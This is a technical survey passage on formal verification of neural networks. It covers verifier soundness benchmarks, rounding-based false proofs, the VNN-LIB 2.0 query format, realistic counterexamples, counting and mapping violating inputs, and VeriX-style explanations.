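A tool with no recorded errors may still have given wrong answers that no other tool refuted. On a 2026 benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a violation, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have been better at these queries, but the results can't confirm that. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

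*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with SoundnessBench, a set of 26 models with 206 planted counterexamples. The researchers trained each network to give a wrong answer at chosen points that are hard to find with the usual gradient-based attacks. Since they know that a violation exists, they can recognize a false proof even if every other tool fails to find the counterexample. Their own tests with the benchmark exposed bugs in several leading verifiers.

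The contest uses a smaller selection. In 2025, all 50 properties were false, so a tool could have scored full marks without being able to prove anything. The 2026 version has 60 queries, and five tools each proved 14 of the properties, so the queries no longer all have violations. CORA, which gave 18 false proofs in 2025, made no errors in 2026 but found no counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations, more than any other tool, but also made its only error of the contest on this benchmark.

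The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench for the contest, so rankings based on it call for caution. Its origin matters less for detecting false proofs, because anyone can check a planted counterexample by running it through the network. But passing the benchmark doesn't show that a verifier is sound. The networks in the contest use only a few standard operations, so a bug in how a verifier handles any other operation would go unnoticed.

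A second benchmark, SAT ReLU, also has known answers. Its designer generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, and converted each into a small network that violates its property exactly when the formula has a solution. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on it in 2025.

### When a correct proof fails in practice

Rounding can lead even a verifier without bugs to produce a false proof. Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the network in use computes with rounded ones, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the one in use.

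Jia and Rinard demonstrated this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They looked for images that a complete verifier could only just prove robust, so that a very small error could change the outcome. They then searched the supposedly safe region around each image and found inputs that the network misclassified when it was run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that allowing for rounding in the verifier's own calculations isn't enough to solve this problem. Doing so gives reliable bounds on the network's exact output, but the deployed network produces a rounded output, and the verifier may lack information about the order or precision of the operations. They built networks that detect these features of the computer they run on and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable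 to these networks.

The toy network shows how such detection could work. Its output on (1, 0.35, 0.8) is either 0.5 or 0.5000000000000001, depending on the computer. An extra neuron that subtracts 0.5 and multiplies the result by 10^16 would therefore give either 0 or about 1.1. Later layers could use that difference to switch the network between safe and unsafe behavior.

An attacker builds networks like these deliberately, so we can't use them to estimate how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. They matter most to people who have to verify a network from a supplier they don't trust.

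### What VNN-LIB 2.0 settles

Some disagreements between tools arise because the query is ambiguous. In *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), Roy, Antony and colleagues list the faults of the first version of the VNN-LIB query language. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted different variants of it. It also had no way to specify a query's number type, and no precise definition of the mathematical problem a query represents. Two verifiers could therefore give opposite answers to the same query and both be right, one for real numbers and the other for rounded ones.

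Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that December. After a line with the version number, the query for the toy network would look like this:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float64 [3])
  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.0) (<= X[2] 1.0)))
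(assert (> Y[0] 0.5))
```

As in the first version, the last line of the query describes the violation rather than the property. "float64" means this query is about 64-bit floating-point numbers, but the standard also defines how to interpret queries over real numbers. Roy and colleagues wrote the definitions in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, so developers can use them to prove that a verifier interprets queries correctly.

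The new version also allows queries about several networks or several runs of the same network, so a counterexample can contain more than one input. For example, a monotonicity property may require that a larger input never lead to a smaller output, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs that violates this requirement. The 2026 contest included 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a violation in every one.

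VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves it to a separate description of the network format to specify the exact function each network represents. Roy and colleagues call this description a network theory. ONNX has no formal definition of this kind. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but it has not announced a release date. A query about the input (1, 0.35, 0.8) can therefore specify 64-bit numbers but not the order of the additions, even though the answer depends on that order.

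## Counterexamples that look like noise: image classifiers

A counterexample can pass every check in the competition and still be useless to an engineer. Every input to an ACAS Xu network describes some encounter between two aircraft, however strange, but most combinations of pixel values that an image classifier accepts are not pictures of anything. Even if each pixel in a 14-by-14 image could only be black or white, there would be about 10^59 possible images, almost all of them noise. If a verifier can return any of these images, it will probably return one that no camera or scanner would ever produce.

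Local robustness properties avoid most of this noise because they only cover small changes to a real image. But they don't cover other images that nobody has collected yet. To check a classifier on all realistic images, an engineer has to give the verifier a definition of "realistic". Nobody can write this definition pixel by pixel, so some researchers use a second neural network to provide it.

### A property with a second network in it

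In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) propose properties that combine logical statements with neural networks. Their main example is a car that must slow down whenever a stop sign is in view. An engineer trains a network g to detect stop signs, and the property becomes "if g detects a stop sign, the driving network outputs 'decelerate'".

They tested the idea on small classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two versions of one property show what the second network contributes:

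- **Without it:** whenever the classifier labels an image as the digit c, its confidence is above δ.
- **With it:** whenever the image resembles the training data and the classifier labels it as c, its confidence is above δ.

Confidence here is the chosen digit's score minus one-tenth of the sum of the other nine scores. If the chosen digit scores 15 and the others add up to −20, the confidence is 17. The formula is linear, so the solver can handle it, but the result is not a percentage.

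The second network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The one for MNIST compresses 196 pixels into a layer of 10 neurons. It reconstructs an image well only if the image has the patterns it learned in training, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Xie and colleagues count an image as realistic if no pixel changes by more than ε in the reconstruction.

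The verifier receives the equations of both networks, with the same input variables. It searches for an image that the autoencoder reconstructs to within ε at every pixel and for which the classifier outputs c with confidence at most δ. The reconstruction condition amounts to two linear inequalities per pixel, so Xie and colleagues needed only small changes to Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex.

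The same construction works on the toy network. Suppose x1 and x2 are nearly equal in all the training data. An autoencoder could compress the three inputs to two numbers, the average of x1 and x2 and the value of x3, and output the average twice. It would turn the counterexample (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), with a largest error of 0.4. Since y exceeds 0.5 only if x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5, any counterexample has a reconstruction error above 0.25. The verifier would therefore return UNSAT with ε = 0.1, but SAT with ε = 0.3, for example with (0.75, 0.2, 0.4), where y = 0.55.

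### Noise and recognizable digits

Xie and colleagues ran 1,000 queries with the autoencoder on their digit classifiers, using different values of ε and δ, and found a counterexample every time. This is not surprising, because they had not trained the classifiers to satisfy the property. The two counterexamples they show are recognizable digits.

Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find any that looked close to the original data. They judged the images by eye and don't say how many of the counterexamples found with the autoencoder were recognizable, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

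A recognizable digit at least gives an engineer useful information, such as a style of handwriting that the training data should cover better. But it doesn't show which pixels are responsible for the low confidence. Methods for selecting input features address that question.

### VeriFlow and the most typical images

A reconstruction error can't be read directly as a probability, so an engineer who sets ε to 0.1 can't tell whether this admits half of all realistic digits or almost none. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) replaces the autoencoder with a flow model, which lets the user restrict verification to, for example, the most typical 1 percent of images.

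A flow model is a reversible network that turns random numbers into realistic data. For images of 10 by 10 pixels, it takes 100 random numbers and produces 100 pixel values. Because it is reversible, it can also recover the random numbers from an image and calculate the image's probability density, a measure of how typical the image is.

The verifier searches over the 100 random numbers instead of the pixels. Abu Zaid and colleagues join the two networks, so each candidate passes first through the flow model and then the classifier. The restriction to typical images becomes a restriction on the random numbers. The flow model's design keeps this restriction simple enough for a linear solver.

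The random numbers follow a Laplace distribution, whose density depends only on the sum of their absolute values and increases as that sum gets smaller. The density of the more common normal distribution depends on the sum of their squares, which is not linear.

The layers of the flow model must also preserve this ranking. One type of layer splits the numbers into two groups, leaves the first unchanged, and adds to the second an amount that a small ReLU network computes from the first. For example, if the amount is ReLU(first − 1), the pair (2, 5) becomes (2, 6), and subtracting 1 from the second number reverses the step. This shifts values without stretching or compressing the space, so it doesn't change the density. The other layers change the density by the same factor everywhere. The most typical 1 percent of images therefore correspond exactly to the random numbers whose absolute values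 add up to at most some limit r.

Abu Zaid and colleagues compared counterexamples on a classifier with about 90 percent accuracy. They tested whether its confidence was above 17 for every image it labeled as a 7, then repeated the test for 8. When the verifier could choose any image, it returned noise. When they used a flow model to restrict it to the most typical 1 percent, it returned images that resembled a 7 and an 8. They note that autoencoders give visually similar results, so the advantage of the flow model is control over probability.

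They also searched for atypical digits that the classifier labels with too much confidence. Again, the verifier returned noise when run without the flow model and odd-looking digits when run with it. However, the paper describes the search region once as the less typical end of the distribution and once as the most typical 1 percent, so it is unclear which images this test covered.

### Why "typical" images can still look wrong

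Abu Zaid and colleagues found that the restriction to the top 1 percent often failed to exclude unrealistic images. Solvers tend to return extreme points, which are rare in a flow model's training data.

These points can be extreme. The absolute values of 100 numbers drawn from a standard Laplace distribution usually add up to about 100, and the limit r for the top 1 percent is about 78. A solver may stay within this limit by setting one number to 78 and the other 99 to zero. The resulting point has a high density by the formula, but the chance of drawing a number that large at random is less than 1 in 10^33, so the flow model has had no opportunity to learn what image should correspond to it.

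Abu Zaid and colleagues had better results with a different distribution, which keeps the sum small however many numbers there are. They still describe calibrating these regions as an open challenge. Until someone solves it, "top 1 percent" describes only the flow model's mathematics, and users have to look at the counterexamples to see whether they are realistic.

### When a violation is not a mistake

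Even a small change to a real image can produce a misleading counterexample. Afzal's (2026) doctoral thesis, *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, gives the example of a handwritten 0 that the verifier α,β-CROWN altered until a classifier labeled it as a 6. The altered image does look like a 6, so a person might accept either label, and few people would call the classifier's answer a mistake. The counterexample is still a real violation, unlike spurious ones or those that appear only because of rounding.

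Afzal counts a counterexample as a false positive if a domain expert would accept the classifier's label for the altered image, and as a true positive otherwise.

Asking experts about thousands of images is impractical, so Afzal took votes from other classifiers instead. For MNIST, he used nine classifiers and normally accepted a label if at least three of them predicted it. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, he used 13 classifiers and required four votes. He then checked the results by hand for one network per dataset.

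| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the vote | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| False positives that the vote missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives according to the hand check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The thesis gives the last figure for MNIST as 12.86 percent, but its counts give 11.4 percent. Either way, the vote missed more than half of the false positives. Across all the networks in the study, it classified 5.7 percent of the MNIST counterexamples and 3.4 percent of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples as false positives, so the true shares are probably higher.

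In one of Afzal's remedies, the classifiers vote before verification on which labels fit the original image, and the verifier searches only for errors outside that set. On the same MNIST network, this reduced false positives from 79 to 22, which was 3.2 percent of the counterexamples. Proofs rose by 13 and true positives by 44, so in many cases the verifier had originally stopped at a harmless violation when there was a serious one nearby.

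### Searching only for confident errors

Afzal's other remedy is to ignore errors that the classifier makes with low confidence, on the grounds that a person can review those decisions. An altered image must keep its original label unless the classifier's confidence is below a threshold τ. In one example, a classifier labels a photograph as a horse with 86 percent confidence, but labels a slightly altered version as a deer with 24 percent confidence. With τ set to 80 percent, α,β-CROWN proved that no alteration of the permitted size causes a confident error.

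Confidence here is a percentage from the softmax function, which divides e^(score of the chosen class) by the sum of e^(score) over all classes. Linear solvers can't handle these exponentials, so Afzal has the verifier search for a wrong class whose score exceeds every other score by at least δ = −ln(100/τ − 1).

For a threshold of 80 percent, δ is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the chosen class leads by exactly this margin and only the runner-up matters, the confidence is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent. Any smaller lead gives a lower confidence, so an UNSAT answer rules out every error above the threshold. But if all nine other classes tie for second place, the same lead gives only 4/(4 + 9), or 31 percent. A SAT answer can therefore come with an input whose confidence is well below the threshold, and the user has to run the classifier on it to find its confidence.

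*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) instead approximates the softmax function with straight-line pieces. The approximation error grows with the number of classes, which limits the method to networks with two to five outputs.

How much the threshold helps depends on whether the classifier's confidence is informative. On German traffic signs, Afzal's 45 queries gave 42 violations and three timeouts at every threshold, including 98 percent. A barely visible change to an 80 km/h sign made one network classify it as "120 km/h" with 99.99 percent confidence. These networks had 100 percent confidence on every original image, so the threshold filtered out no violations.

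The MNIST networks had the opposite problem. Their confidence was below 57.5 percent on every original image, including those they classified correctly. A network with such low confidence can easily avoid making errors with more than 80 percent confidence, so proving that it does is not very reassuring.

The confidence threshold can also exclude real errors. It excludes the altered horse classified as "deer", which is a true positive by Afzal's criterion because the image still looks like a horse. The verifier would also still report a false positive if the classifier were very confident, as it might be that an ambiguous digit is a 6. Afzal measured the share of false positives only for the remedy that uses the vote, so there is no figure for how many the confidence threshold removes.

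### Failures outside the second model's range

Adding an autoencoder or a flow model to a query can't create a false violation. Any counterexample to the restricted property also violates the original one, and an engineer can confirm this by running the classifier alone. However, an UNSAT answer covers only the inputs that the added model accepts.

In the toy example with ε = 0.1, the autoencoder rejects (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), so the verifier reports that the restricted property holds. But x1 and x2 may have been nearly equal in the training data only because the engineers collected it under similar conditions. If the two values differ in operation, the network can still fail on this input.

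The MNIST autoencoder could exclude many genuine digits, because a single badly reconstructed pixel is enough to reject an image. Xie and colleagues don't report how many real digits meet their condition. An engineer could estimate this by running the autoencoder on real digits it wasn't trained on and counting how many meet the condition.

With VeriFlow, the user chooses how many of the less typical images to leave out. A proof for the most typical 1 percent of images doesn't cover the other 99 percent, even if the flow model is perfect. Including more images makes the search harder. In one test, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region for which ERAN, an incomplete verifier, needed only 20 milliseconds, but ERAN doesn't return counterexamples when a property fails.

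The stop sign property also holds if snow covers part of a sign and neither network recognizes it, even though the car then doesn't brake. Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data from the first, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing organizations could supply such networks.

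This advice reduces the risk but can't remove it, and Afzal's results show that the risk is real. His nine voting classifiers had learned from the same dataset as the networks under test. Checking by hand, he found a genuine error in 13 of the 48 cases that the vote had marked as false positives. In those cases, other classifiers had given the same wrong label.

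## The whole set of violating inputs: counting and mapping failures

A realistic counterexample is more useful than one that looks like noise, but it is still a single input. An engineer deciding whether to retrain a network, restrict its use or accept the fault also needs to know how much of the input region fails, and where. Some methods estimate the share of inputs that break the property, while others compute the failing region itself.

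### The counting problem

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) replace the verifier's yes-or-no question with a count. Given a network, an input region and a set of forbidden outputs, they count the inputs in the region that lead to a forbidden output. A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, so they round each input to a fixed number of decimals. Dividing the count by the total number of rounded inputs in the region gives the violation rate.

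The violation rate is more meaningful than the count, which grows with the number of decimal places allowed in the inputs. In the toy network, 152 of the 1,331 inputs with one decimal place violate the property (11.4 percent), as do 118,050 of the 1,030,301 inputs with two (11.5 percent).

Counting violating inputs is at least as hard as verification, because a count of zero means that the property holds. Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. Their proof builds on one by Katz and colleagues that turns a logical formula into a network. For example, "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. Each assignment that makes the whole formula true corresponds to exactly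 one violating input. An algorithm that counted violations in polynomial time could therefore count the solutions of any such formula in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do.

The paper's exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether any input in the region violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If no input violates it, the violation rate is zero, and if none satisfies it, the rate is 100 percent. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. In the toy network, y can't exceed 0.5 when x1 is at most 0.5, so the first cut rules out half the cube. A cut at x2 = 0.5 rules out half of the rest. But the boundary of the violating region is slanted and the pieces are boxes, so the algorithm has to keep cutting the boxes that cross the boundary until it reaches single grid points.

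Exact counting is slow even for small networks. With two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, it took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours.

### An estimate with a guarantee

Marzari and colleagues therefore also propose CountingProVe, which counts exactly in one small piece of the region and scales up the result:

1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the region at their median along one input, so that about half of the violations lie on each side.
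2. Choose a side at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count.
4. Double the count once for every cut, then multiply it by 2^(−β), a factor slightly below 1.
5. Run the whole procedure t times and keep the lowest estimate.

After s cuts, each violating input has a 1 in 2^s chance of still being in the piece. Doubling the count s times therefore gives the right number on average, even if the cuts were uneven. If the first cut in the toy network is at x1 = 0.5, every violation falls on one side, so the estimate is either zero or twice the true rate, and the two average to the true rate.

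The factor 2^(−β) lowers this average to slightly below the true value. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so a single estimate is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest of t estimates is too high only if all of them are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(−7), or 0.8 percent. The result is therefore a lower bound on the violation rate with more than 99 percent confidence.

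Bad cuts can make the bound useless, but they don't make it less trustworthy. If every run began by cutting the toy network at x1 = 0.5, about half of the estimates would be zero, so the lowest estimate would be zero too.

The same procedure also estimates the share of inputs that satisfy the property, and subtracting this from 100 percent gives an upper bound on the share that violate it. Each bound has a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that both are right is at least 98.4 percent.

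Narrower ranges take longer to compute. On one network with a true rate of 55.22 percent, the settings above gave a range of 54.13 to 57.5 percent after 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and t = 5, the method took 32 seconds but gave a range of 19.39 to 84.35 percent.

### Property 2 on the collision avoidance networks

Marzari and colleagues applied CountingProVe to property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks, which forbids giving "clear of conflict" the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. For N2,7, the network used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and vertical separation will be lost in 60 seconds, they found a violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. The calculation took four hours.

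They add that, with inputs given to three decimals, the lower bound amounts to at least 23,547 violating points, whereas a verifier returns one. The real number is far larger. The 23,547 points are 2.35 percent of 1,001 × 1,001, the size of a grid over only two inputs that each range from −0.5 to 0.5 in solver units, as the two angles do. A grid over all five inputs of property 2 has about 200 billion points, and 2.35 percent of those is about 5 billion, so the percentage is more reliable than the count.

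One purpose of counting is to choose the safest of several networks that all violate a property, but these results are too imprecise for that. The highest lower bound among the listed networks is 2.35 percent, for N2,7, and the lowest upper bound is 2.50 percent, for N3,2, so every network's range overlaps every other's. The method also can't confirm that a property holds. On five networks that satisfy property 3, it gave upper bounds between 2.26 and 2.88 percent.

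Marzari and colleagues report that property 2 fails on 34 of the 45 networks, but their own check with α,β-CROWN proved that it holds on one of the 34, N3,3. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), Bak, Tran and colleagues settled the property on all 45 with an exact method and found violations on 39. The six that Marzari and colleagues did not report are N5,3 and the five networks from N1,2 to N1,6. Das and Mohalik's figure of 43 matches neither result. Either at least four of the proofs by Bak and colleagues are wrong, or Bak's group and Das and Mohalik tested slightly different versions of the property.

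### From a violation rate to a probability

A violation rate equals the probability of failure only if every input in the region is equally likely. Encounters between aircraft aren't spread evenly over all distances, angles and speeds, so a violation rate of 3 percent doesn't mean that the network fails in 3 percent of real encounters.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, let the user specify how likely different inputs are. Their algorithm splits the input region and separately adds up the probabilities of the pieces it has proved entirely safe and those it has proved entirely violating. In the toy network with equally likely inputs, the algorithm can prove 75 percent of the cube safe with the two cuts at 0.5. The box with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at most 0.1 fails entirely and makes up 1 percent of the cube. The probability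 of failure therefore lies between 1 and 25 percent, and further splits narrow the range.

These bounds are certain to hold, unlike CountingProVe's. On a set of robustness problems for ACAS Xu, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

### Computing the exact region with star sets

A rate gives the size of the failing region but not its location. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compute the region exactly by passing the entire set of inputs through the network at once.

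The method represents the set as a star set, or star, which contains all points of the form c + α1·v1 + ... + αm·vm, where c is a fixed center, the v's are fixed directions, and the coefficients α satisfy linear inequalities. The weighted sums in a layer change the center and the directions but not the inequalities. At a ReLU whose input z can be positive or negative, the method splits the star in two. It adds z ≥ 0 to the first star's inequalities and z < 0 to the second's, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the second star.

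In the toy network, the coefficients can simply be the inputs x1, x2 and x3. The method then works as follows:

1. It starts with one star, whose inequalities keep each input between 0 and 1.
2. The neuron h1 splits this star according to whether x1 − x2 is negative.
3. The neuron h2 splits both halves according to whether x2 + x3 − 1 is negative, which makes four stars.
4. The method adds y > 0.5 to each list. The two lists with h1 inactive now have no solution, and the other two describe the violating inputs.

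Each remaining list describes a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Together, the polytopes contain every counterexample and no other inputs.

### The toy network's failing region

The larger of the toy network's two polytopes contains the violating inputs for which h2 is inactive. These inputs satisfy x1 − x2 > 0.5 and x2 + x3 ≤ 1. The first condition selects a triangle from the square of possible x1 and x2 values, with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) and area 1/8. Above each point of the triangle, x3 can range from 0 to 1 − x2, so the polytope's heights at the three corners are 1, 1 and 0.5. Its volume is the area of the triangle times the average height, or 1/8 × 2.5/3 = 10/96.

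When both neurons are active, the conditions are x2 + x3 > 1 and x1 − 2·x2 − x3 + 1 > 0.5. Together with the limits x1 ≤ 1 and x3 ≤ 1, these define a pyramid with corners at (0.5, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 0.25, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.5). The last three corners lie on the face of the cube where x1 = 1 and form a triangle of area 1/2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1/16. The first corner is 0.5 away from that face, so the volume is 1/3 × 1/16 × 0.5 = 1/96.

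The cube has a volume of 1, so 11/96 of all inputs, or about 11.5 percent, violate the property. The counterexample (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) lies in the larger polytope and does not show that the smaller one exists.

### How the number of polytopes grows

Each ReLU can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2^N of them. Usually there are far fewer, because many neurons keep the same phase throughout a star and don't split it.

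Tran and colleagues demonstrated the method on the ACAS Xu network N2,8 with the input region of property 3. They made up a property that the network violates. It forbids a "clear of conflict" score of at least 15.8 together with a "strong right" score of at most 15.09. The network has 300 neurons, but the analysis produced only 421 stars, 60 of which contained violations. Assembling the complete set of counterexamples from these stars took about one second.

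Larger input regions produce many more stars. For property 2 on N4,2, Bak and colleagues followed 484,555 combinations of phases, which took 11 minutes on one laptop core and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and their program explored hundreds of millions of combinations before it found a violation. It could stop there because one counterexample was enough, but a complete map would have required exploring all the remaining combinations too.

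Image classifiers are harder still. Tran and colleagues tried the exact method on five digit classifiers with a one-hour time limit, and it finished only on the smallest, which has 140 neurons. Bak and colleagues consider the exact method the wrong approach for large networks that process images.

### Enclosing the unsafe inputs

An approximate region is easier to compute than the exact one. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, calculate a region that contains every violating input but may also contain safe ones. They do this to speed up verification, not to explain violations.

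They replace each ReLU with a straight line plus a range of possible errors, which makes the output a linear function of the inputs and the errors. The condition for an unsafe output then becomes a condition on the inputs. In the toy network, both ReLUs receive values between −1 and 1. On that range, ReLU(z) equals z/2 plus an error between 0 and 0.5. The output is therefore at most

(x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5 − (x2 + x3 − 1)/2.

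This exceeds 0.5 only if 2·x2 + x3 < 1 + x1, so every input that fails this condition is safe. These inputs make up exactly half of the cube. Koller and colleagues then repeat the calculation on the part that remains, where the neurons' ranges can be narrower and the errors smaller. If nothing remains, the property holds.

An engineer could use the network for inputs outside such an enclosure and switch to a backup system for inputs inside it. This would be safe, but the backup would run more often than necessary. After one pass on the toy network, it would take over for 50 percent of inputs, although only 11.5 percent cause violations. The input (0, 0, 0), for example, lies inside the enclosure even though its output is 0.

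### Grading violations by severity

A map that marks every violation the same way can exaggerate a problem, since some violations matter much less than others. In the method from *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025), an analyst sorts the possible outputs into levels before verification. The method then reports whether the network's behavior is safe, tolerable ("abstract safe") or unsafe.

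For the toy network, an analyst might tolerate outputs between 0.5 and 0.75 and treat anything higher as unsafe. Repeating the volume calculation with a limit of 0.75 shows that about 3 percent of all inputs are unsafe. Another 8.5 percent violate the original property but are tolerable.

The paper tests the idea on a simulated robot that has to follow a person without colliding. In one situation, where the person walks towards the robot, moving straight back fast enough is safe, and backing away slowly and turning is tolerable. The robot's response remained tolerable when the researchers added a bright patch to the camera image or noise to all the inputs, but became unsafe when they blacked out pixels to imitate a broken sensor. Ordinary verification would have reported three violations without distinguishing between them.

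Grading can also save computation. For example, a verifier's approximate bounds may not determine whether a network will classify a road sign as "stop" or "yield". If the analyst has grouped both as safety-critical signs, the verifier can report a tolerable result without determining which label the network will assign.

The value of the result depends on how the signs are grouped. A driver who treats a yield sign as a stop sign loses a little time, but the opposite mistake can cause a crash. Putting both signs in one group treats the two errors as equally acceptable. The researchers suggest that the vehicle could slow down and stop for either sign. This would remove the danger, but the system's safety would then depend on that rule as well as on the network.

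### When a map is easier to read than a point

A map is easiest to read when the network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. A two-dimensional map of an ACAS Xu region can show two of the five inputs, with the other three fixed, as in the *SpecRepair* map of intruder positions. Covering ten values of each fixed input would require 1,000 maps, so someone has to choose which to look at.

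That choice can be misleading. In the toy network, a slice at x3 = 0.4 shows a triangle of violations covering 12.5 percent of the square, and at x3 = 1 the triangle shrinks to 6.25 percent. A slice at x2 = 0.5 shows no violations, so an engineer who saw only that slice might think the network was safe.

The inequalities behind the map can't replace a drawing, because there can be too many to read. Tran and colleagues prove that a star can gain one inequality per neuron, so each of the 60 violating polytopes in N2,8 could have up to 300 in addition to the original limits on the inputs. The toy network's region is simple enough to describe in one sentence: the output is too high when x1 − x2 is greater than 0.5 plus any amount by which x2 + x3 exceeds 1.

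Slices stop being useful for images. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a slice that varies two of them holds the other 782 fixed. There are more than 300,000 possible pairs, and an engineer would learn nothing about handwriting from most of them. A violation rate would still be easy to read, if anyone could compute it for a network of that size. But a single counterexample is itself a picture, which a person can compare with the original digit at a glance.

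## The input features that force an outcome: VeriX and its successors

Maps of the failing region don't work for images, but an engineer can still look for the parts of a single counterexample that are responsible for the failure. One way is to find a set of input features whose values force the network to fail, whatever values the other features take.

Researchers developed this kind of explanation for ordinary predictions, such as a network labeling an image as a 2. The definition only requires an outcome to explain, and that outcome can be a violation.

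### Minimal sufficient subsets

Let x be an input, f the network, and O a set of outputs that contains f(x). To explain a prediction, O is the set of outputs in which the chosen label has the highest score. To explain a violation, O is the set of outputs that the property forbids. Let R be the region in which the inputs may vary. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every x′ in R with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, the output f(x′) is in O.

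The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing. A sufficient subset S is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Checking minimality only requires testing the removal of each feature individually, because fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied this idea to neural networks. Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to facts that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the candidate facts are statements such as "feature 1 has the value 3". An explanation is a subset of these statements that, together with the network's constraints, logically implies the prediction.

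In one of their examples, a model receives two integers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. On the input (3, 2) it outputs 1. "The first integer is 3" is a minimal explanation, because one positive number is enough to make the output 1. "The second integer is 2" is another.

### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find a minimal sufficient subset is to try to remove the features one at a time:

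1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in R, and ask a verifier whether the outcome can now change.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, leave the feature free. If it is SAT, fix the feature again and save the input that the verifier found.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient subset. The method is the same one used to extract a minimal unsatisfiable core, applied only to the constraints that fix the inputs.

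For the toy network and its counterexample (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the outcome to explain is the violation, y > 0.5. The verifier must therefore search for an input with y at most 0.5, the reverse of the original query.

| Free features | Lowest possible y | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0.7, at (0.9, 0.1, 1) | The violation remains, so x3 stays free |
| x3 and x1 | −0.1, at (0, 0.1, 1) | The violation can disappear, so x1 is needed |
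| x3 and x2 | −1, at (0.9, 1, 1) | The violation can disappear, so x2 is needed |

The explanation is that x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1 force the violation whatever the value of x3. It applies only to this counterexample. The input (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) also violates the property, with an output of 0.6, but raising x3 to 1 lowers the output to 0.3 and removes the violation, so the explanation for this input must include all three features.

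The saved inputs show why each remaining feature is needed. They are counterexamples to the claim that the outcome can't change, so in this case the network behaves correctly on them. Comparing them with the original requires care, because the free features may have changed too. In (0.9, 1, 1), for instance, x3 differs from its original value although only x2 is needed.

### VeriX on digits, signs and taxiways

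In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) used the deletion algorithm to explain the predictions of image networks. Their tool, VeriX, lets each free pixel change by at most a chosen amount ε. It uses the verifier Marabou, with a limit of 300 seconds per check.

VeriX frees the least influential pixels first. To rank them, it changes each pixel separately, for example by setting it to zero, and measures how much the network's confidence changes. This order lets VeriX free the pixels that hardly matter before the free set contains any that could change the prediction.

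Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), with ε set to 5 percent for the digits and 0.5 percent for the signs. They compared it with two faster methods that give no proof. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behavior near the input. Anchors divides the image into segments and samples randomly to look for segments that almost always preserve the prediction.

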